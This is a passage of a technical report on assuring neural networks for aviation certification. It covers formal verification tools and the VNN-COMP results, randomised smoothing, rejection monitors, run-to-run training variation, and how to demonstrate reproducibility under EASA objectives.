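ReLU, a common building block of modern networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose *y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*), where *a* and *b* each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the requirement is that *y* is at most 0.3. Only one of the two terms can be positive at a time, so *y* is the distance between *a* and *b*. Its true maximum is 0.2, so the requirement holds.

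Interval bound propagation calculates a lowest and a highest value for each quantity, layer by layer:

1. *a* − *b* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does *b* − *a*.
2. After ReLU, each term lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. Their sum *y* lies between 0 and 0.4.

The calculation is fast and its answer is correct, since *y* never leaves this range. But it ignores the fact that the two terms cannot both be large, so the method cannot prove the requirement even though it is true.

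Splitting the problem at *a* = *b* restores the information. If *a* is at least *b*, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 0.2. If *b* is at least *a*, the reverse holds. These cases cover all inputs, so *y* ≤ 0.2. Splitting the inputs also works, because if the program halves the ranges of *a* and *b*, intervals give at most 0.2 in each of the four resulting boxes.

Exact methods continue such splitting until every case is resolved. They encode the network as a set of equations with a choice at each ReLU, on or off, and use a solver to search the region for an input that violates the requirement. With enough time, the solver either finds one or proves that none exists, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU. Splitting the inputs instead of the ReLUs is practical for five inputs, but not for the thousands in an image.

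The leading tools therefore try to split as little as possible. Instead of plain intervals, they keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. In the example, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds 0.5*z* + 0.1 while *z* is between −0.2 and 0.2. Adding this limit for both terms gives

*y* ≤ 0.5(*a* − *b*) + 0.1 + 0.5(*b* − *a*) + 0.1 = 0.2

The inputs cancel, and the proof succeeds without splitting. Larger networks usually need splitting, so the tools use branch and bound, which combines linear limits with splitting wherever the limits are too loose.

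### What the tools can handle

An annual competition compares these tools on common problems. In 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report, eight teams submitted tools and seven finished, on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool called α,β-CROWN, which uses linear limits with branch and bound, won both times. Some of the 2026 problems give an idea of the range:

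| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may change | Permitted change | Average time limit per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of encounters | 2 minutes |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 2 to 16, in the robustness problems | 5% to 40% | 6 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 of full brightness | 100 seconds |
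| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | Changes to selected pixels, or to all of them | 20 minutes |

The last row does not mean that verifiers can handle any image network of that size, because it covers only the problems that the organisers set, and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing. The proposers also chose some problems for their difficulty. For the vision transformers, they removed the images on which an attack succeeded within 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and those that a simple method could easily verify. A tool's success rate on the remaining problems is therefore a poor estimate of its success rate on ordinary images.

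The transformers also illustrate a conflict between verifiability and accuracy. They were kept shallow and narrow to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of undisturbed images correctly. A proof that a disturbance of 1/255 leaves their answers unchanged would therefore be of little use to an assessor.

Collins Aerospace contributed the second row of the table to give the researchers a realistic case from future avionics. As well as checking that an answer stays constant, its problems check that the estimate of remaining life moves in the right direction when the readings shift, or stays within an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. The direction and range requirements come from engineering knowledge about the component, so proving them relates more directly to the intended function than proving robustness to arbitrary noise.

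With realistic networks, many verification attempts will end without an answer, and the pass rule must specify how to count them. Suppose an applicant draws 500 images at random, proves the property for 430, finds a counterexample for 25 and runs out of time on 45. The property then holds for between 86% and 95% of the sample. If the requirement is 90%, the applicant can keep working on the 45 unresolved cases. If it is 99%, the model has failed and more computing time will not help. The applicant should count an unresolved case as a failure until someone resolves it.

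The tools can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so a tool gains by guessing only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. One entrant, SobolBox, relies on sampling to report some properties as proved, and its developer describes these results as highly confident but unsound. The tool that came second, vibecheck, was written in two months with an AI coding assistant. This does not necessarily make it less accurate, but an applicant who relies on any of these tools has to show why the tool's proofs can be trusted. One run of the network is enough to confirm a counterexample, but an error in a proof can go unnoticed. Using a second tool with a different method is a sensible precaution.

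Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 2026 the organisers therefore stopped accepting counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted inputs. They still gave full points for a counterexample whose output fell short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, but did not count it against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the limit may still depend on the details of the calculation. An applicant can avoid this problem by proving that the correct answer's lead in score is larger than any reduction that rounding and conversion could cause, as in the score-based stability requirement.

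### Randomised smoothing

For networks that are too large for these methods, randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee. It replaces the classifier with a new one that adds random noise to the image many times, runs the original network on every noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the network gives the winning answer with probability *p*, which must be above one half, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

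*R* = σ · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so noise of 0.25 gives a radius of 0.58.

The formula assumes the worst possible arrangement of wrong answers. Changing the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The winning answer loses probability fastest if all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary, 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. Even then, the winning answer keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. This argument holds for a network of any size or design.

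The guarantee is statistical because *p* can only be estimated. If all of 459 noisy copies give the same answer, the applicant can claim with 99% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99. On average, up to one such certificate in 100 could be wrong. To be 99% confident that 500 certificates are all correct, the applicant needs 1,077 copies of each image. More copies also increase the radius, but slowly. With 10,000 identical answers and noise of 0.25, the radius is 0.83.

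A radius of 0.58 is smaller than it sounds because it limits the length of the combined change to all pixel values, which here run from 0 to 1. If all 786,432 of the runway network's input numbers change equally, each can change by only about a sixth of a grey level. Even this radius requires the network to give the same answer in 99% of cases under noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, which would hide many distant obstacles.

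The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the aircraft would have to run the network hundreds of times for every image. Because these runs are a random sample, their vote can occasionally differ from the smoothed classifier's true output. Ben Braiek and Khomh class smoothing as a way to make a model more robust. An applicant who uses it changes the model and must therefore test the new one.

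### Between the sampled points

EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13 but currently limited to local evaluations. Belkacem and colleagues agree, except for special cases with few inputs. They rate statistical methods as suitable for exploring corner cases, and formal methods as useful for this when combined with statistical ones. They made this judgement in advance, without measurements, but it fits the competition results.

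An assessor may object that local proofs leave nearly all of the ODD uncovered. For a model with five inputs, a box that spans 1% of each range fills one ten-billionth of the ODD. Five hundred such boxes, if they do not overlap, fill one part in 20 million, and proofs inside them imply nothing about the space between them.

This objection is decisive against a claim about the whole ODD, but it does not affect the combined requirement described earlier. That requirement covers only a stated share of the images and is tested on a random sample, which represents a population that includes the images between the sampled ones.

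An applicant can cover the whole domain when the model has only a few inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes an earlier study that divided part of the ACAS Xu domain, with three varying inputs, into 304,000 adjoining boxes. A fast approximate method checked whether the network's possible advice in each box agreed with the original lookup table. Exact solvers then checked the undecided boxes, and any that remained unverified were listed for special treatment. The paper's newer work instead checks the network at every point of a fine grid, which, unlike the boxes, does not cover the values between those points.

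Vidot's thesis gives a useful method for cases where a property holds almost everywhere. Its example is a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, which should move in only one direction as certain inputs worsen. The method divides the input space and calculates upper and lower limits on the share of its volume where the property fails. An assessor must not read that share as a probability, because one per cent of the volume may contain a fifth of all landings.

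### Small pixel changes and fog

The second objection is that the regions in these proofs have the wrong shape. A simple model of fog replaces each pixel value *v* with *tv* + (1 − *t*)*A*, where *A* is the brightness of the fog and *t* is the share of light that gets through. If half the light gets through fog with a brightness of 200, a dark vehicle with a pixel value of 40 appears at 120. This is a change of 80 grey levels, while the proofs for the vision transformers allow a change of only one. Enlarging the region to allow changes of up to 80 levels in every pixel would not help, because the region would then include images in which the vehicle had vanished.

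The applicant can instead make *t* the input. A short calculation in front of the network turns a clear image and a value of *t* into a foggy image, and the proof covers all values of *t* from, say, 1 down to 0.5. Only one number varies, so the tool can split its range as finely as necessary. Since real fog thickens with distance, a better version would also need the distance to each part of the scene.

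Some of the competition's problems extend this idea with a second network that generates images. In one problem, this network generates the view from a taxiing aircraft, given the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A controller uses the generated image to steer the aircraft. The verifier treats the two networks as a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

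A proof about the combined network covers every image that the generator can produce, but no others, so it does not apply to a wet taxiway at night if the generator has never learned to produce one. The applicant now has to question the realism of the generator instead of the shape of the region, which is easier to investigate because generated images can be compared with recordings. For fog and rain, condition tests with real images will remain the main evidence, and proofs like these can cover the values between the grades.

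### When rejecting an input counts

A model cannot be expected to work on every possible input, so the system around it may need to detect unsuitable ones. Ben Braiek and Khomh see this out-of-distribution detection as a way to mark where the model's learned patterns stop applying. Outside the ODD, rejecting the input can fully satisfy the requirement, because no useful output was promised there. The applicant must then show that the system rejects the input in time and that the crew or another system can take over.

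Within the ODD, rejection should count as acceptable only if the requirement allows it and limits how often it may happen. Otherwise a monitor could meet the requirement by rejecting every input. Suppose that an obstacle detector would miss 100 obstacles in 1,000 foggy encounters, and that a monitor rejects 240 of those encounters, including 95 of the 100 with misses. Five misses then go unnoticed, or 0.5% of all encounters, but the crew gets no help from the detector in 24% of encounters. The applicant should report both figures. A 24% rejection rate may be acceptable to a crew that is taxiing slowly, but an automatic landing system that disengages at 50 feet creates a new hazard.

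The obvious basis for rejection is the model's own confidence, and EASA asks for an indication of confidence in the constituent's output under objective EXP-04. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that such estimates are reliable only on data to which the model generalises well. A network can be very confident in a badly wrong output when the input is unfamiliar.

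Their landing system therefore adds a check adapted from satellite navigation. The network predicts where the runway's corners are in the image and how uncertain each prediction is. A program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these corners, then calculates where the real runway's corners would appear from there. If the predicted and calculated corners differ too much for the predicted uncertainties, the system rejects the output. Overconfidence makes this check stricter, since a small predicted uncertainty allows only small differences. Valentin and colleagues report that the check can detect and reject faulty outputs on a public set of runway images.

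The check misses some errors because the four corners provide only eight coordinates, and the program uses them to estimate six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. This leaves only two independent ways for the corners to disagree. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, they fit together perfectly and the system accepts them. Detecting this error requires separate information, for example from satellite navigation.

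In the hybrid systems described in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a program checks each input before using the network. If the input belongs to a case that failed verification, the program returns the answer from the original table instead of rejecting the input. The crew loses no assistance, so the applicant can count these cases as correct, and only the memory they take up limits their number. Like the tight generalisation bounds for ACAS Xu, this solution depends on already having the right answers in a table.

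## Why two training runs give different models

If the developer of the obstacle detector runs the same training program twice on the same data, the two detectors will usually have different parameters. They will probably miss about the same share of obstacles, but not always the same ones. Part of this variation comes from randomness that developers deliberately include in training, and part comes from the way computers add numbers.

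### What a random seed controls

Developers use random numbers in training for four main purposes:

- Initial weights: most of a network's parameters are weights, which multiply the signals between its units. Units that start with identical weights would all learn the same thing, so the program gives them random values.
- Data order: the program shuffles the examples before each pass through the data (an epoch), then works through them in small batches.
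- Augmentation: the program flips, shifts or crops images at random to get more variety out of the same data.
- Dropout: at each step the program switches off some units at random, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

These numbers only look random. A generator calculates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) adds that a fixed seed makes training reproducible only if the rest of the computing environment stays the same.

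| Source of variation | Does a fixed seed control it? | What else the developer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial weights, data order, augmentation, dropout | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| Order of additions in parallel sums | No | Use deterministic routines, where the library has them |
| Automatic choice of numerical routine | No | Switch it off |
| Several processors that update the model without waiting for each other | No | Make them wait |
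| Library versions | No | Keep the same versions |
| Type of processor | No | Train on the same type |

A library may automatically choose a routine for a calculation by timing several and keeping the fastest. A brief delay can change which one it keeps, and different routines add numbers in different orders. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes an industry test of training speed, lists this among the causes of run-to-run variation. In its task of learning to play Go, the number of epochs needed to reach the target varied considerably even with a fixed seed. *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (2025) similarly reports that retraining a model called TRUNK with the same pipeline, seed and GPU hardware produced a different tree structure.

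### Why the order of additions matters

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. In this arithmetic,

(10<sup>8</sup> − 10<sup>8</sup>) + 1 = 1, but 10<sup>8</sup> + (−10<sup>8</sup> + 1) = 0

Near 10<sup>8</sup>, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. The computer therefore cannot store −10<sup>8</sup> + 1 = −99,999,999, and rounds it back to −10<sup>8</sup>.

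A neural network's computation consists mostly of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among many threads that run at the same time. In some routines, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. This changes the result of a single operation only slightly. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a difference of 0.003% in one test of the output of cuDNN, a widely used library of GPU routines. Setting a random seed does not make this variation repeat. Switching it off reduced speed by about 15%.

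A processor that always adds in the same order does not fully solve the problem either. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained networks on Google's TPU, a chip that is deterministic by design, and varied only the order of the 50,000 training images. When they put all the images into a single batch, each step used the sum over all of them, so the order should have made no mathematical difference. The networks still made different predictions because reordering the images changed the order in which the chip added the same numbers.

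### How training amplifies a tiny difference

Summers and Dinneen tested how small a change could be and still affect the trained model. They trained a 14-layer ResNet, a common type of neural network, on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour images in ten classes. They first trained it with every source of randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing one initial weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

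The two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. After all 500 epochs, both were about 90% accurate, but they were still different networks. Over 100 runs, each with one such change, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when all the sources of randomness varied freely.

Each training step calculates a correction from the current weights. Slightly different weights give a slightly different correction, so a small difference between two runs can grow with each step. The experiment used about 98 steps per epoch, so a difference that grew by 6.5% at every step would be a hundred million times larger after three epochs. Real growth is less regular, but a large final difference doesn't require a large change at any single step.

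For a linear model with a convex loss, the difference between two runs hardly grows. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit in such a model altered none of its test predictions, but the variation returned when they added a single hidden layer. Convexity also keeps two runs close in the stability proof by Hardt and colleagues.

The individual sources of randomness are hard to tell apart. Summers and Dinneen varied the initial weights, the data order, the augmentation and the cuDNN rounding one at a time, with 100 runs for each, and the standard deviation of accuracy was always between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points. Their effects do not add up, because any one source is enough to change the course of training. Keeping the runs identical for the first 50 epochs reduced the variation very little.

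The effect of a small change to the initial weights depends on how long training lasts. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) multiplied one initial weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the networks with and without this change gave different predictions for 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. In short training runs, the change caused noticeably less disagreement than a new seed.

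### What the tools contribute

*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of variation caused by software. According to Zhuang and colleagues, it compared several deep-learning libraries on one type of hardware, and the variance was largest for LeNet-5, a small early image network.

Zhuang and colleagues extended the comparison to several types of processor and separated the two kinds of cause. They fixed the seed but left the tools nondeterministic in one set of runs, then made the tools deterministic and varied the seed in another. For a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, pairs of networks disagreed on 14.68% of test images with tool noise alone and 14.89% with seed noise alone. Fixing the seed therefore removed hardly any of the disagreement. Average accuracy was 76.6%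 in both cases.

They also measured how much longer training takes with deterministic routines. The table gives GPU time as a percentage of the normal time. The last column is for a small test network whose filters ranged from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

| GPU | Ten widely used networks | Test network, by filter size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P100 | 101% to 211% | 284% to 746% |
| V100 | 101% to 185% | 129% to 241% |
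| T4 | 101% to 196% | 117% to 196% |

Zhuang and colleagues give the highest overhead as 746%, but that figure includes the normal training time as 100%, so the extra time is 646%. Deterministic mode is slower because the library has fewer routines to choose from. The slowdown depends so much on the network and the processor that a developer should measure it before deciding it is too great. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that replacing the one non-deterministic operation in a conventional network increased training time by only 1%.

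Changing the computer can affect a model more than changing the seed. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) ran three experiments five times each on every combination of 13 hardware and four software environments, which gave 780 results. Differences between environments alone produced an accuracy range of more than 6%, even with deterministic examples. This range is not directly comparable with the standard deviations from Summers and Dinneen, because a range over many environments is wider than a standard deviation. Still, it suggests that an archived seed may not be enough to reproduce a model on new equipment in ten years.

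The 2026 medical study shows that training can be repeated bit for bit. Its developers replaced the random initial weights with fixed mathematical functions, fixed the batch order and used deterministic operations, and a checksum confirmed that independent runs gave identical models. When they shuffled the batches instead, the results had a standard deviation of 0.005 over 20 runs. Training was therefore still sensitive to batch order, and a different fixed order would probably have given a different but equally repeatable model.

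Variation between runs can be much larger when there is little training data. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 3 percentage points over 80 runs of a 50-layer ResNet on a very small training set. The paper attributes this variation to non-deterministic GPU operations because eight runs had given a similar average. That comparison shows eight runs were enough to estimate the average, but it cannot separate GPU noise from other causes.

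### Large models and batched requests

Repeated training runs of large language models are expensive, so there is less evidence about them. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026), a personal blog post, describes seven extra runs of a small language model. Changing the initial weights affected the result quite a lot, while other randomness during training had little effect. This seems to contradict Summers and Dinneen, but seven runs is very few. The training may also have been too short for the different sources of randomness to have similar effects, as in Jordan's shorter runs.

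Recent work on large models is more concerned with inference, which is the use of a model after training. A frozen model should give the same output for the same input, but a language model on a busy server may not. *LLM-42* (2026) explains the mechanism:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, so the batch size depends on the traffic.
2. The GPU routines split their sums differently for different batch sizes.
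3. The additions happen in a different order, and the results differ slightly.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rounding usually doesn't change which token is most probable, but it can when two are almost tied, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that the whole text can diverge from there. Many of these models use 16-bit numbers, which are rounded more coarsely. The common BF16 format keeps 8 significant binary digits instead of the 24 in 32-bit numbers, so its rounding is 65,536 times coarser. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that higher precision can reduce the differences but doesn't guarantee that they disappear.

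Mixture-of-experts models depend on other users' requests in a further way. They send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, which have limited capacity, so the other requests in the batch can affect which subnetworks a token reaches. According to *DiFR* (2025), He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size remove much of the variation, as long as the model, software and device type stay the same.

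An obstacle detector that always processes one image at a time avoids the batching problem in flight. The problem can still arise in the laboratory if engineers test the detector on batches of 64 images to save time. Batching is one of several ways the trained and deployed models can differ.

### Whether the variation matters

Jordan argues that in ordinary training, most of the variation in accuracy between runs is an artefact of the finite test set. He trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best runs exceeded 95%. He then divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

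One run may classify a borderline image correctly and the next may get it wrong. Jordan found that success on one borderline image barely predicts success on another, so the number of errors varies between runs like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. From the individual images' error rates, he calculated that such tosses would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed standard deviation was slightly higher, at 0.149 points. He attributes the excess to variation that would remain even with an unlimited test set, and estimates the standard deviation of that variation at 0.033 points.

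For a task with two classes, he derives a simple approximation for the variance of the test error between runs:

variance ≈ error rate / (2*n*)

where *n* is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 5%, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 0.5 points for 1,000. Training many detectors and submitting the one with the best test result would therefore gain almost nothing in service, besides weakening the test as evidence.

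*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) presents the opposing view. It calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. In its example, a simple model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at a rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. If the observed rate is 0.1 per day, β = 0.2 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.6 with *D* = 2 fit the data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 1.5%. The early data cannot show which pair is right, so the forecast depends on where the fitting program happened to start.

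D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They tested the networks on altered images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
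| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images. Results on the ordinary test did not predict which networks would do well. However, the largest differences occur in conditions for which no applicant could submit these networks, because they all perform so badly. When the brightness is changed, the networks still work fairly well, and the spread is only about three times the spread on the ordinary test.

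D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random starting values. The networks' results varied significantly more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the networks had nearly identical confidence on images from the four familiar cameras but clearly different confidence on images from the new one. An applicant who replaces a camera after certification could have the same problem.

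The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both D'Amour and colleagues and Jordan found no more variation on ordinary ImageNet images than chance would produce. Jordan also found that the real variation between networks grows when the test images differ from the training images. For ImageNet networks, it was 0.034 points on ordinary images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. However, he found real variation of about 2 points without any such change when he adapted BERT-Large, a language model, to a new task with a small data set.

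As with the retrained detectors in the section on stability, models with equal accuracy can classify the same input differently. On a two-class task, two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on between 0% of inputs, if they make the same errors, and 10%, if they have no errors in common.

Jordan proves, following earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, that the rate at which two training runs disagree equals their error rate under class-wise calibration. Class-wise calibration means, for example, that among images which 30% of runs label as a cat, 30% are cats. The rule fits the CIFAR-10 networks of Summers and Dinneen, which had 10% errors and 10.7% disagreement. It fits less well for D'Amour's ImageNet networks, which had 24% errors but disagreed on only 16% of images. Developers should therefore measure disagreement instead of inferring it from accuracy.

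When two models make different errors, it matters for a safety assessment whether those errors are scattered or concentrated in one condition. Suppose two obstacle detectors each miss 100 of 10,000 test encounters, of which 200 are in fog. One misses 10 of those in fog and the other misses 50. Both have an overall miss rate of 1%, but their miss rates in fog are 5% and 25%.

The evidence that seeds cause such differences within the tested conditions is still weak. Zhuang and colleagues report that accuracy for a single class varied up to 4 times as much as overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and up to 23 times as much on CIFAR-100. But each class has only a tenth of the test images in CIFAR-10 and a hundredth in CIFAR-100, so chance alone would make its accuracy vary about 3 and 10 times as much, respectively. D'Amour and colleagues tested a skin-disease classifier on four skin types and found more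 variation than chance would explain in one of them (*p* = 0.03). Four independent tests would produce at least one *p*-value that low about 11% of the time even if there were no real differences.

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that deterministic tools are critical for AI safety. These tools make it much easier to find the cause of a fault and to show how a particular model was produced, but they do not make the model better. In the fog example, a developer with a fixed seed and deterministic routines could exactly reproduce either the detector that misses 25% of foggy encounters or the one that misses 5%.

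## Demonstrating that training is reproducible

Under Objective LM-07, EASA asks the applicant for "evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process". It does not specify how similar the resulting models must be, or whether a repeat run may use a new seed or a different computer. Depending on these conditions, the applicant may need one extra training run or several hundred.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) defines reproducibility as the degree to which the same inputs, processes and tools give "exactly the same or similar results according to specified similarity criteria". The applicant has to supply the criteria. The paper defines repeatability as the precision of measurements that the same operator repeats within a short time, at the same place and with the same equipment. Both definitions keep the tools the same, so neither clearly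 covers a rerun on another type of computer.

The annex proposes the standard deviation as a metric for both properties, but a standard deviation of accuracy cannot show whether two models make the same mistakes. The Population Stability Index, which the annex proposes for stability, has a similar weakness because it only compares how often values fall into each of several bands. If two detectors each raise a warning in 10% of encounters, the index for their warnings is zero, even if they never warn about the same encounter.

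### Four possible claims

An applicant can make four claims, listed from the strictest standard of similarity to the loosest. A checksum is a short number calculated from a whole file that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes.

| Claim | Low-level requirement for the obstacle detector | Test | Extra training runs | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical weights, same machine | A rerun on the original computer shall give the same weights | Compare checksums | 1 | Whether another seed or computer would give an acceptable detector |
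| Identical weights, another machine | A rerun on a different type of GPU shall give the same weights | Compare checksums | 1 for each type of GPU | Whether another seed would give an acceptable detector |
| Same predictions, within a tolerance | A detector trained with a new seed shall disagree with the submitted one on at most 50 of 10,000 fixed encounters, in at least 90% of runs, with 95% confidence | Compare outputs | 29 | Whether the predictions they share are right |
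| Same requirements met | A detector trained with a new seed shall meet every requirement, in at least 90% of runs, with 95% confidence | Verify every detector in full | 29 | How the detectors differ in conditions that nobody tested |

The first two claims concern a single seed, while the last two cover all the seeds the developer might have used. An applicant can therefore pass the strictest test and still fail the loosest one, because a lucky seed produces the same good detector every time, but other seeds may produce worse ones.

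One matching checksum is also weak statistical evidence, since it shows with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of reruns would match. The applicant has to add an engineering argument by listing the operations in the training program and explaining why each always adds its numbers in the same order.

For an accurate detector, the performance requirement may already imply the third claim. If two detectors each miss at most 0.25% of the 10,000 encounters, they can disagree on at most 50 of them. The third claim is more useful for continuous outputs, such as the position of a runway corner, where the tolerance could be three pixels.

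The fourth claim relates most directly to safety, but the test that uses 459 encounters and allows no misses fails a detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% more than a third of the time. If 29 such detectors each faced 459 fresh encounters, the chance that all would pass is less than two in a million. A test with 10,000 encounters and at most 75 misses protects the assessor equally well, and a detector with a miss rate of 0.1% will almost never fail it. The applicant should use separate data for these tests, so that the results for the 29 detectors cannot influence which one the team submits.

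### Bias and variance in LM-07

Under the first half of LM-07, the applicant should account for the bias-variance trade-off when choosing a model family. EASA's anticipated means of compliance also relies on this choice for reproducibility. The family should be complex enough to keep bias low, but not so complex that variance becomes high. The guidance on LM-07 does not mention random seeds or computers.

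Bias and variance describe how a prediction would vary over the training sets that the developer might have drawn. If the true value for an input *x* is *f*(*x*), and the model trained on data set *D* predicts *h*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*), then

E[(*h*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) − *f*(*x*))²] = (E[*h*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*)] − *f*(*x*))² + Var(*h*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*))

The first term on the right is the square of the bias, and the second is the variance. Suppose two families of models estimate the distance to an obstacle 100 metres away, and the developer trains each on five data sets.

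| Family | Five estimates (m) | Bias (m) | Variance (m²) | Mean squared error (m²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 90, 91, 89, 90, 90 | −10 | 0.4 | 100.4 |
| Complex | 80, 120, 95, 105, 100 | 0 | 170 | 170 |

The simple family gives much more consistent results and has the lower mean squared error, but all its models are wrong by about 10 metres, so low variance is evidence only of consistency.

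EASA suggests several ways to estimate the two quantities. One is to test the model on held-out data, and the others retrain it on altered data. In k-fold sampling, the developer divides the data into *k* parts and trains *k* models, each without a different part. The bootstrap draws a new data set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% not at all. The jack-knife, described under stability, leaves out one example or group at a time.

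Reproducibility concerns repeated training on the same data, so these methods measure something broader. The total variance of a prediction is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance caused by the data + average variance between runs on the same data

Neither part can be negative. If the developer changes the seed along with the data and the total is still small, the variation between runs must also be small on average. Resampling can therefore support the third claim. If the total is large, the developer cannot tell from it which part is responsible.

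To find how much of a neural network's variance comes from the choice of data, it is better to measure the variance between runs on unchanged data and subtract it from the variance between resampled runs. If resampled runs have a variance of 170 m² and runs on unchanged data have 150 m², the choice of data accounts for about 20 m². Keeping the seed fixed while resampling does not separate the effect of the data from that of training randomness. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing one weight by the smallest possible amount was enough to produce a noticeably different network, so changing the data will do the same even with the same seed.

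The usual number of runs is also small. Five-fold sampling gives five models, and any two of them share three quarters of their training data. Even if the models were independent, five acceptable ones would show only, with 95% confidence, that at least 55% of runs are acceptable.

EASA mentions random initialisation under LM-11 as a possible source of instability, and expects managing such effects to help make the learning process repeatable. An applicant who retrains with new seeds on unchanged data should therefore cite the results under both LM-07 and LM-11.

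### A different variance in LM-08

Under LM-08, the applicant shows that the bias and variance of the selected model meet the levels set in the training requirements. For this objective, EASA measures bias as the mean error on the training data, *E*<sub>in</sub>, and variance as the statistical variance of that error. This variance seems to describe how one model's errors differ across many inputs, rather than how several models differ on the same input, which is the textbook definition.

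For a classifier, the variance of the error over the training data gives no information beyond the error rate. If the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the model gets a share *p* of the training data wrong, the variance is always *p*(1 − *p*). A detector that misses 0.3% of the obstacles in its training data has a bias of 0.003 and a variance of about 0.00299. A network that has memorised its training data has zero bias and zero variance by these measures, however much its predictions would change with another data set or seed.

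For a distance estimate, the mean and variance of the error depend on whether the error keeps its sign. Suppose a model overestimates the distance by 10 metres on half the examples and underestimates it by 10 metres on the rest. Its signed errors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 m², but its absolute errors have a mean of 10 metres and a variance of 0.

LM-08 could also refer to the variance of *E*<sub>in</sub> between training runs, because the formula for LM-04 defines *E*<sub>in</sub> as one average over the whole training set, and a single number has no variance. Measuring this would require retraining, but the variance would still be close to zero for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly.

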